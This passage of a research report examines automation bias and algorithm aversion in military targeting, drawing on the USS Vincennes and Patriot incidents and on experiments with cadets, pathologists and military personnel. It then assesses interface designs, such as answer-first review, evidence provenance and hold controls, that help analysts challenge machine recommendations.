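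Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crist thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

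Kahn and colleagues claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues go further and state that the crew rejected a correct identification.

The Navy officer's investigation supports the part about climbing. On identity, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. The system recorded only one identification code from Flight 655, of a kind that civilian aircraft transmit. But Iranian military aircraft had also used such codes and sometimes flew along commercial routes. Speed could not distinguish the airliner from an F-14 either, because it was flying at about 380 knots when the missiles hit and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

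Aegis therefore had accurate data that fitted an airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft as one. The crew themselves had entered the track into the system as an F-14. Crowe even said that the sensors gave no clear sign that it was not an F-14, which is generous, since the steady climb and the missing military code should at least have raised doubt. Crowe's first public account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his early statement that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it.

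The *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the machine had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such answer to reject. Some officers had correct altitude data in front of them and apparently did not look at it.

### The rules after the attack on the USS *Stark*

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. According to Crowe's summary, the rules made clear that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships.

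The rules still required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and fired on it, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. The crew relied on this exception because they took the aircraft's course and silence as signs of hostile intent.

Other instructions made it hard for an aircraft from Iran to appear harmless. Ships had to label every track that originated there "unknown assumed enemy". A standing order from before the *Stark* attack warned that a suicide attack was most likely to come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. An officer who took this warning literally could not treat a normal climb along a commercial route as proof that an aircraft was harmless.

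Flight 655's silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf noted that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency, one of the two that the *Vincennes* used. The standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The crew was also ordered to point fire-control radar at Flight 655. This can serve as a warning, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it. If the pilots had replied on the international distress frequency or turned away, they might have saved the aircraft. Crowe blamed them for not monitoring that frequency.

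The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe said at the news conference on the findings that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. This was in effect a rule to proceed unless the threat was disproved, with only minutes to disprove it. Crist said he would have the "assumed enemy" guidance corrected. The British board criticised the Patriot rules on similar grounds, because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

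### Does pressure favour the answer that permits action?

The officers on the *Vincennes* believed a shouting colleague over the altitude on their consoles, so pressure does not always push people towards the machine. One hypothesis that fits both this case and the Patriot case is that pressure favours whichever answer permits action, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The Patriot crew had a symbol that permitted them to fire, and the *Vincennes* crew had a spoken report. The hypothesis also explains why the *Vincennes* crew kept trusting a single stray code from one instrument while overlooking several minutes of contrary data from others.

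Rogers's own conduct is evidence against the claim that pressure always pushes people towards the machine. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, and headquarters had agreed, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that matched an attacking fighter. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, so waiting until it was about nine miles away cut his safety margin by roughly two minutes. Someone who wanted only a reason to shoot would not have waited. Perhaps pressure matters most at the end, when a new report that favours firing arrives and nobody has time to check it.

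Expectation is the first of at least two other explanations. The Patriot crew was watching for missiles, and the *Vincennes* had received warnings about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", which is similar to confirmation bias and leads people to reject data that do not fit what they expect. In both cases the expected answer was also the one that permitted firing, so we cannot tell whether the crews accepted it because they expected it or because it allowed them to fire.

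The second is that firing on weak evidence can be reasonable when waiting may be fatal. Suppose a captain thinks that a real attack would kill 100 people if he failed to stop it. If a mistaken shot would kill the two men in an F-14, he saves lives on average by firing whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2 per cent (2 ÷ 102). If a mistaken shot would kill 290 people in an airliner, the chance has to be above about 74 per cent (290 ÷ 390). The 100 is invented, and the sum leaves out the danger of starting a wider war, but it shows how the F-14 label favoured firing, by making an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem less deadly. Crowe argued that the label made little difference because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat anyway, but an unidentified aircraft might have been full of passengers.

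Both cases also led to inquiries because somebody fired at the wrong aircraft. Crews who held fire under similar pressure rarely get a published investigation. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, according to the Department of Defense. On 2 July the USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14. We cannot tell from two disasters how often pressure leads to a wrong shot, or whether the same crews would have done better without it.

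### From air defence to the analyst's desk

The people on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot battery feared for their own lives. An analyst who reviews target nominations is usually in no immediate danger and, if the target is a building, can often wait a day. If the target is a rocket launcher that may leave in ten minutes, the work is closer to air defence. Analysts also handle far more files, and their software may be harder to correct. The British board could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but software that has learned to score targets from data may have no list of criteria to inspect.

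Some of the weaknesses are the same, however. The adviser on the *Vincennes* passed on a colleague's word without checking the source, much as reviewers can pass on an old database label. The Patriot crew treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a threat, but the cause was a broken transponder. Some staff in the Minab case reportedly took the lack of a warning as evidence that a file was sound, when in fact the software was not checking.

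For a targeting staff under pressure to produce strikes, approving a strike is the answer that permits action. If the hypothesis holds there, an analyst might accept a high threat score without question and explain away a low one. The first would look like automation bias and the second like algorithm aversion, but the same pressure would have caused both. Training analysts only to doubt the machine would then help with high scores but could make them more likely to dismiss low ones.

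A force could use its own records to test whether pressure makes staff defer to the machine or pushes them towards striking, if it logs recommendations to hold as well as recommendations to strike. It would compare how often staff overrule each kind in busy and quiet weeks, using files of similar quality. If pressure makes staff defer to the machine, they should overrule both kinds less often when they are busy. If it pushes them towards striking, they should overrule recommendations to strike less often and recommendations to hold more often.

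## How often do people accept wrong machine advice in experiments?

A force can tell from its logs how often staff overrule their software, but often not whether they were right to. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it. The rate in two recent studies ranges from about 4 to 18 per cent, partly because the researchers counted different cases. In Skitka's experiment, students doing several tasks at once followed about two-thirds of an automated aid's wrong instructions.

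### Identifying aircraft at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, describes a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and did the same task in 2022. Those 702 came from a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used for a study published in 2024.

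Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds that went like this:

1. The participant saw a partly obscured aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. A "team member" offered an identification. The researchers described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In about one round in nine, no advice came.
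3. The screen reminded the participant of the first answer, and the participant kept or changed it.

In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always check the advice against the picture. The analysis of wrong advice therefore uses only the five easier rounds, in which cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

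### Three error rates from the same data

These percentages understate how readily people followed wrong advice, because the AI was right in about half of the trials included. The paper's regression covers only the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. It estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Most of the increase comes from leaving out the trials with correct advice.

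Even these rates include people who had already misidentified the aircraft and then received wrong advice that agreed with them. For a human check, the more important case is someone who has the right answer and gives it up. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so the last row gives a rough estimate based on practice scores. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, and the estimate assumes that their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate.

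| Trials counted | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only trials in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The public scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, so some of the public's switching may reflect doubt about the aircraft more than trust in the machine. But skill does not seem to explain the whole gap, because the gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores.

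### Did people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them better at accepting good advice.

This count of 516 seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, although according to the paper it covers only those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. In the experiment, 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. If the count does include nearly all of them, a cadet who answered "friendly", was correctly told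 by the AI that the aircraft was friendly and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

A rough correction assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, or 258. Cadets who were right at first 77 per cent of the time would already have agreed with it in about 199 of those. Subtracting these from both the 258 trials and the 229 recorded rejections leaves 59 trials in which cadets could have rejected good advice and about 30 in which they did, a rejection rate of about half. This rate is very sensitive to the cadets' assumed initial accuracy. It falls to about a quarter if they were right at first 85 per cent of the time, and rises above 60 per cent if they were right 70 per cent of the time.

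So cadets may well have been reluctant to take good advice, but the published figures can't show that this was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who keeps their answer may be confident in it without distrusting the machine.

### What the words "extensive testing" did

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. They changed them about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) as for a human one (6.1 per cent). What they were told about testing made little difference to the 702 young members of the public, but people in Horowitz and Kahn's full sample of 9,000 changed their answers significantly more often for the better-tested adviser.

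The exact switching rates are uncertain. The paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, and it doesn't explain the difference. If the cause of this discrepancy affected both descriptions of the adviser equally, cadets still switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested.

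Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. But in this experiment the researchers had set the advice to be right or wrong at random, so the adviser labelled "tested" was no more reliable than the other one. The cadets could not have known this and had to take the researchers' word for it.

Analysts are in a similar position when a general tells them that a system has proved itself. The West Point result suggests that official endorsement could make people give up their own answers more often, whether or not the system deserves it. The effect could be stronger in a real command, because a general has more authority than a line of text in a survey, or weaker, because analysts who use a system for months see some of its mistakes. It matters exactly what a commander endorses, because success at finding tanks in desert imagery does not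 show that a system can identify a militant from telephone records. Analysts who know what the tests covered can see where to be careful.

### Why training may not explain the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. More of them were men (72 per cent against 43) and more had studied science or engineering (59 per cent against 36). They were also more sceptical of AI, disagreeing on balance that it is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

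The three-year gap between the surveys makes the comparison even harder, because many people became much more familiar with AI between 2022 and 2025. The paper argues that this matters little, since recognising an aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge. But people's trust in an algorithm may well depend on whether they have seen one make mistakes. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested in AI than the rest.

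According to Defense One (2026), one of the study's hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust a faulty system. The experiment could not test this directly because it did not put either of its two groups under more pressure than the other. Both had the same time limits, and the paper does not report separate results for the 10-second and 7-second limits. Participants also had no superior, no production target and no penalty for disagreeing with the adviser.

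Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In targeting, the machine's nomination often comes first, so a reviewer may have no answer of their own to defend. And the study measured only errors of commission. When no advice came, participants could not change their answer before moving on to the next aircraft, so the researchers could not see whether people relax when a machine gives no advice. Some staff reportedly relaxed in this way with Maven before the Minab strike.

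### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

A medical experiment tested time pressure more directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. More than half of the specialists had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, the same specialists assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Both times, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

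A common kind of DNA test needs a sample with about 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers used that figure as the line between a right and a wrong decision. They counted automation bias when a specialist working alone had been on the correct side of the line but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, just under 7 per cent in both conditions.

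Time pressure did seem to make these errors larger. In the cases of automation bias, the final estimate was wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Specialists also gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried, moving an average of 54 per cent of the way towards it from their own estimate with the countdown and 48 per cent without it. This difference was statistically significant.

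A shift of this size can matter when a rule sets a cut-off. Imagine an analyst who would estimate 50 civilian deaths in a strike, while the software predicts none. If analysts responded as the pathologists did, the final figure would be 26 without time pressure and 23 with it. Under a casualty threshold of 25, the first estimate would send the file to a higher headquarters and the second would leave it with the local commander. (The estimates and the threshold are invented.)

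The AI reduced the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when specialists crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI, they corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

The finding that time pressure left the rate unchanged is weaker than it looks. With only 19 cases in each condition, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, even if we treat every estimate as independent. The data are therefore compatible with a rise from 7 to 11 per cent. The AI may also not have caused some of the reversals, since people often change their answers when they look at a difficult image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI help.

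Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also note that pathologists usually feel hurried by a backlog of cases rather than a countdown. Targeting staff can face both kinds of pressure. A launcher about to leave is like a countdown, and a list of 1,000 buildings is more like a backlog. An experiment with 20 images can't show how reviewers behave after 11 hours of working through a backlog.

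### Does a decision to kill make people more cautious?

Researchers disagree about whether people trust machines less when lives are at stake. The evidence on each side mostly measures different things.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a fictional AI system that the US Army was using in a large war. The versions differed in purpose, precision, autonomy, expected casualties and several other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.68 for those that collected intelligence, 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. International regulation increased trust, which is another sign that approval from an authority affects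 how people see a machine.

One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion. But the officers only stated how much they would trust a system. None had to accept or reject an actual recommendation, so the survey did not measure an error rate. Lushenko also says the survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep, and cites Holbrook and colleagues (2024) on people trusting machines too much in decisions to kill.

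*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest of these studies. Its two experiments tested 2,015 personnel from the Israeli military, which reportedly uses such software, on a replica of a real targeting system's interface. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected civilian harm was high, according to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted in August in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

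Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information about the basis for the strike eliminated the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming it without data, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

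This is good evidence against the claim that military personnel always defer to software. It doesn't show how often they would approve a wrong recommendation, because the comparison is between two sources of advice. For example, officers might approve 80 of every 100 strikes that people propose and 70 of every 100 that software proposes, with ten wrong proposals in each hundred. They would be more wary of the software, but if they couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones, they would still approve about seven of its ten errors.

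The gap disappeared when people received more information, but for the same reason this is not necessarily an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Higher approval is a benefit if the extra approvals are for genuine targets, but a detailed explanation could also make a wrong nomination more convincing, which would be dangerous.

Caution about killing can also look like distrust of a machine. A participant who refuses a strike that could kill many civilians may doubt the software, or may think the strike needs better evidence. The study partly separates these motives by comparing software with human officers. A recommendation to hold fire would separate them further, because a participant who distrusts the software should discount that advice too, while a cautious one should welcome it.

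One commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, wrote that personnel with more vengeful attitudes towards the adversary approved more strikes. This is relevant to the Israeli officer's argument that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, although a vengeful reviewer could also approve everything the mechanism proposes. Another commenter wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, given the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, since the officers who described those approvals also described orders and pressure from superiors to approve quickly.

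Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a deeper risk than automation bias. He argues that software can produce so many lawful targets that armies lose the restraint their limited capacity used to impose. With enough targets, even a low rate of accepting wrong advice in an experiment could translate into many deaths. If one nomination in ten is wrong and reviewers approve 8.3 per cent of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, 100 nominations lead to about one wrongful strike, and 10,000 lead to about 83.

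### Testing command pressure and rules of engagement

Only one of these studies isolates any of the three pressures in this report. It tested the effect of tempo on medical specialists. None of the studies reports giving participants a quota to meet or a superior who wanted strikes. The accountability experiments came closer to testing command pressure, but they had no such superior either. Rules of engagement have had even less attention. Dobos and colleagues gave all 81 Australian cadets the same order, to fire only after positive identification of hostile intent, so their results can't show the effect of a looser order.

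A better experiment would use teams. Each would have a junior analyst, a supervisor and a commander, and they should be serving personnel of different ranks, because a student who plays a colonel can't affect anyone's career. The team would work through a queue of target files in which the researchers knew every right answer. Researchers would randomly assign each team one version of each pressure:

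- **Tempo:** 30 minutes per file, or five.
- **Command pressure:** a commander who asks for a set number of approved targets, or one who sets no number.
- **Rules:** two independent sources and a hold on doubtful files, or one source and permission to proceed unless someone disproves the nomination.

This makes eight combinations. Counting wrongful approvals would show which combination was worst. To explain why, the researchers would also have to record what happened to each doubt at the four points where it can fail.

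| Condition | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Notice | The analyst's private judgement of the file, before and after seeing the machine's output |
| Time and data | Requests for more evidence, and whether it arrives before the deadline |
| Willingness | The difference between the analyst's private judgement and what the analyst tells the supervisor |
| Power to stop | Whether the doubt reaches the commander unchanged, and what the commander then does |

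The private judgement is essential because it would reveal self-censorship of the kind reported at Central Command. When an analyst recommends approving a file that contains an error, their private judgement would show whether they doubted the file and kept quiet or missed the error.

Recording analysts' private judgements would also help to separate bias from obedience. If an analyst privately doubted a wrong file but approved it under the looser rule, the error came from the rule rather than from trust in the machine.

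The queue should contain real targets as well as mistakes, with a penalty for delaying the real ones, or a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should include wrong recommendations to hold fire, to test whether pressure makes teams more likely to follow the machine or more likely to strike. Some files should also contain a problem that the software fails to flag, such as a school in a recent photograph, so that the experiment captures errors of omission.

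This would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 8 to 16 per cent, researchers would need about 260 wrong nominations on each side of a comparison if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same team tend to be alike, which raises the number to about 490, or 49 teams on each side, assuming ten wrong nominations per team and a correlation of 0.1 between a team's decisions. Every team would count towards all three comparisons, so roughly 100 teams, or 300 people, could test the average effect of each pressure. Testing whether the pressures make one another worse would take more people, but *Black Box Warfare* recruited 2,015 people.

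## Which system designs help analysts challenge an output in time?

Software can make errors easier to notice, speed up checking, give analysts something to cite, and hold a nomination until someone answers a doubt about it. Most experiments on such designs have measured how well people notice errors, and most participants were civilians.

### Judging the evidence before the machine's answer appears

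In the invented case of the compound, the analyst would open a file that shows the drone images and telephone records but hides the label "rocket store". The analyst would choose "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell" before seeing the software's answer. If the two answers differed, the analyst would have to write a line explaining why they kept or changed their own.

The aim is to prevent anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay close to the first answer a person sees, so that the analyst is more likely to notice an error. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) suggest that anchoring helps explain why people conform to targeting software.

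Psychologists call designs like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for about a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

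| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on the same meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also tended to like the most effective designs least. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly.

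Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among the methods with a positive influence. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, and *Who Does What?* notes that some research found forcing could worsen automation bias.

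The closest test with military users is the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues. All the cadets answered before they saw any advice. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

Having analysts record their own answer before seeing the machine's takes longer, because they do some of the work twice. It can also create false confidence. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If an analyst and the software both misidentify irrigation pipe as rockets, their agreement makes the error seem confirmed.

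Even when the label is hidden, an analyst knows that the software flagged every file in the queue, unless the command also mixes in sites that the software passed over. A score like Lavender's comes with no picture to judge, so the analyst would have to read the intelligence on the man being scored, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

### Two reviewers and 100 wrong nominations

The same principle applies when the advice comes from a colleague. In an invented example, 100 wrong nominations reach two reviewers, who each catch 60 per cent of the errors they see. The first reviewer catches 60 and leaves 40. A second reviewer who doesn't see the first one's decisions catches 24 of those 40, and 16 get through.

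Now suppose the second reviewer sees "approved" beside each file and, trusting it, catches only 10 per cent of the remaining errors. The second review then reduces the number of errors only from 40 to 36, though the command staffs two reviews in both cases. Hiding the first approval until the second reviewer has decided takes very little software work.

Two reviewers who work separately may still miss more than 16 errors, because they read the same file. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors can't be detected from the file, such as an outdated database label that nothing else in it contradicts, and each reviewer catches 75 per cent of the other 80. Each reviewer still catches 60 of the 100 errors, but together they miss 25: five of the 80 and all 20 of the undetectable ones. A second reviewer who searches a different source, such as a new satellite image, could catch some of those 20.

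### Showing where each item came from and how old it is

A target record could list each piece of evidence with its source, its collection date, and any other item that depends on the same source. A reviewer who read "IRGC facility, from 2012 imagery" (an invented date) in the entry for Minab would have seen within seconds that the label was old. Listing these details shortens the check and gives an analyst who wants a new image a reason to ask for one.

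The date shown to analysts has to be the date of the evidence itself. For the Minab building, a "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date and reassured analysts even if the evidence was old.

The evidence for this design is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical article, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate, which suggests that they would defer less if corroboration were easier. *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies* (2022) studied people who took over a half-finished analysis in a 30-minute text exercise. It compared showing them which data their predecessor had covered with showing them a history of the predecessor's actions. The comparison was qualitative and does not report how often people caught errors.

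*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) cites a directive on sourcing that US intelligence agencies have had since 2007, but the directive covers the analytic reports they circulate. Applying the same sourcing rules to every entry in a target database would take a lot of clerical work. Some sources are also too secret for the analyst to see, but the record could still give a date and a code number so that the analyst can tell whether two reports came from the same informant. An entry's age alone is a crude warning, because most sites correctly listed as bunkers will still be bunkers ten years later.

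### Why an explanation can increase misplaced trust

Many designers hope to solve the problem by having the software explain how it reached its answer, which is different from giving the user evidence about the target. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes designs that get people to consider the evidence themselves from designs that help them understand the system.

The meals experiment shows how a sound explanation can support a wrong answer. When the simulated AI made a mistake, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For example, it could miss the rice and give precise figures for replacing the carrots. Participants could have spotted the omission by comparing the AI's list of recognised ingredients with the photograph.

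A nomination of the Minab school as a target could have come with an explanation that the building belongs to a naval installation, that the IRGC's navy is a high priority, and that the coordinates match the database. These would look like three separate reasons, although each would follow from the same outdated label.

People may also take the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, without reading it. Buçinca and colleagues think this happens because checking every explanation is tiring. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

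In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An analyst can't check "Crates match known rocket packaging, 84 per cent" from the message alone, but could settle the matter by watching the film if the system linked to the eight seconds in which men open a crate.

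### Displaying uncertainty and contrary evidence

The screen for the compound might show that the software is 62 per cent confident, that farm workers were in the yard on two of the past three days, and that nobody has an image of the open crates. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) describes a similar US directive, under which intelligence analysts' reports should note the causes of uncertainty, state their assumptions and list unknowns that would reduce the uncertainty if resolved. A display like this helps analysts notice a doubtful output, and it also makes them more willing to challenge it, because a junior analyst can point to a line on the screen.

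Showing analysts a confidence percentage may not help much by itself. One version of the meals experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. AI classifiers can also assign high confidence to wrong classifications, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn. Software that treated the Minab database as correct would have had no basis for showing low confidence.

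Showing users contrary evidence looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave users arguments for or against the AI's answer, depending on how much they trusted it, and found that this improved both their reliance on the AI and their accuracy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes users who follow a machine without checking readily accessible contrary evidence from users who know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A better display would mainly help the first group, such as the officers on the *Vincennes* who overlooked the altitude on their consoles.

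An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a live red team that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. To find contrary evidence, the red team would need material that the first program had not used, such as the business listings that reportedly included the Minab school. The article concedes that questioning the machine can use up the time it saved. Analysts will also learn to ignore warnings if every file carries five of them, as doctors do when they get too many alerts.

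### Planting known errors in the queue

A command rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find out by adding test cases to their work for which it already knows the right answer. For example, an analyst sees what looks like an ordinary target nomination for a building the command knows is a clinic, approves or rejects it, and then gets a message that it was a test.

Planted errors remind people that the software can be wrong. They also let analysts find out immediately that an objection was correct, which seldom happens with a real nomination.

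Planting wrong suggestions among correct ones can show whether experience protects people from following a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

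That experiment used wrong suggestions to measure the problem, so it does not show that planting them makes people more careful afterwards. Planted errors may, however, have that effect, because they would make the software seem less consistent than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

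Tests with planted files measure a team's catch rate more reliably than one analyst's. If 20 analysts each receive two planted files per shift, ten days of testing produce 400 results. A team catch rate of 60 per cent would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points. For one analyst's 20 results, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide for a performance report. If an analyst reviews 24 files in a shift, the two tests also take about 8 per cent of the analyst's time.

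Planting errors carries a danger in targeting that it does not in a mammogram study, because a false target could reach a strike crew. The software must block it from every list of approved targets, even if the analyst approves it and the test message fails. Designers will also plant only the errors they can think of, and analysts may learn to spot just those.

### A hold that stays until someone answers

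A doubt that an analyst only writes down can fail to prompt any action, like the 2019 note about Minab. A hold control would attach the doubt to the target. Once the analyst activated the hold, the software would not pass the coordinates to a strike crew until a named officer had read the analyst's own words and answered them.

The hold lets an analyst pause a strike without giving them a veto, because a commander who has better intelligence can lift it but has to record a reason. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that people must keep the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. The record also spreads blame more fairly. Without it, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, an operator whose override goes wrong bears the blame personally.

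The most important setting determines what happens when nobody answers an analyst's hold. If the hold expires after 30 minutes and the nomination proceeds, a busy headquarters can override the analyst by doing nothing. If it never expires, a single mistaken analyst can block a genuine target for days. One solution is to pass an unanswered hold to the next officer up and keep the strike paused in the meantime.

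None of the interface experiments above tested a hold, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on past doubts that led to no action. Its main drawback, the demand on senior officers' time, is easier to estimate. If analysts hold 5 per cent of 1,000 files a day and each answer takes a senior officer 15 minutes, the answers will take 12.5 hours of that officer's time each day. A command that doesn't assign someone to the job will soon start lifting holds in batches.

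### Capping the number of files

A hold helps little if the analyst has no time to find a reason for one. A cap limits the number of files the software releases to what the reviewers on shift have time to check. When the queue is full, new nominations wait, and the screen shows the commander how many are waiting and how many more reviewers are needed to clear them. The commander then has to decide what to do about the shortage of reviewers.

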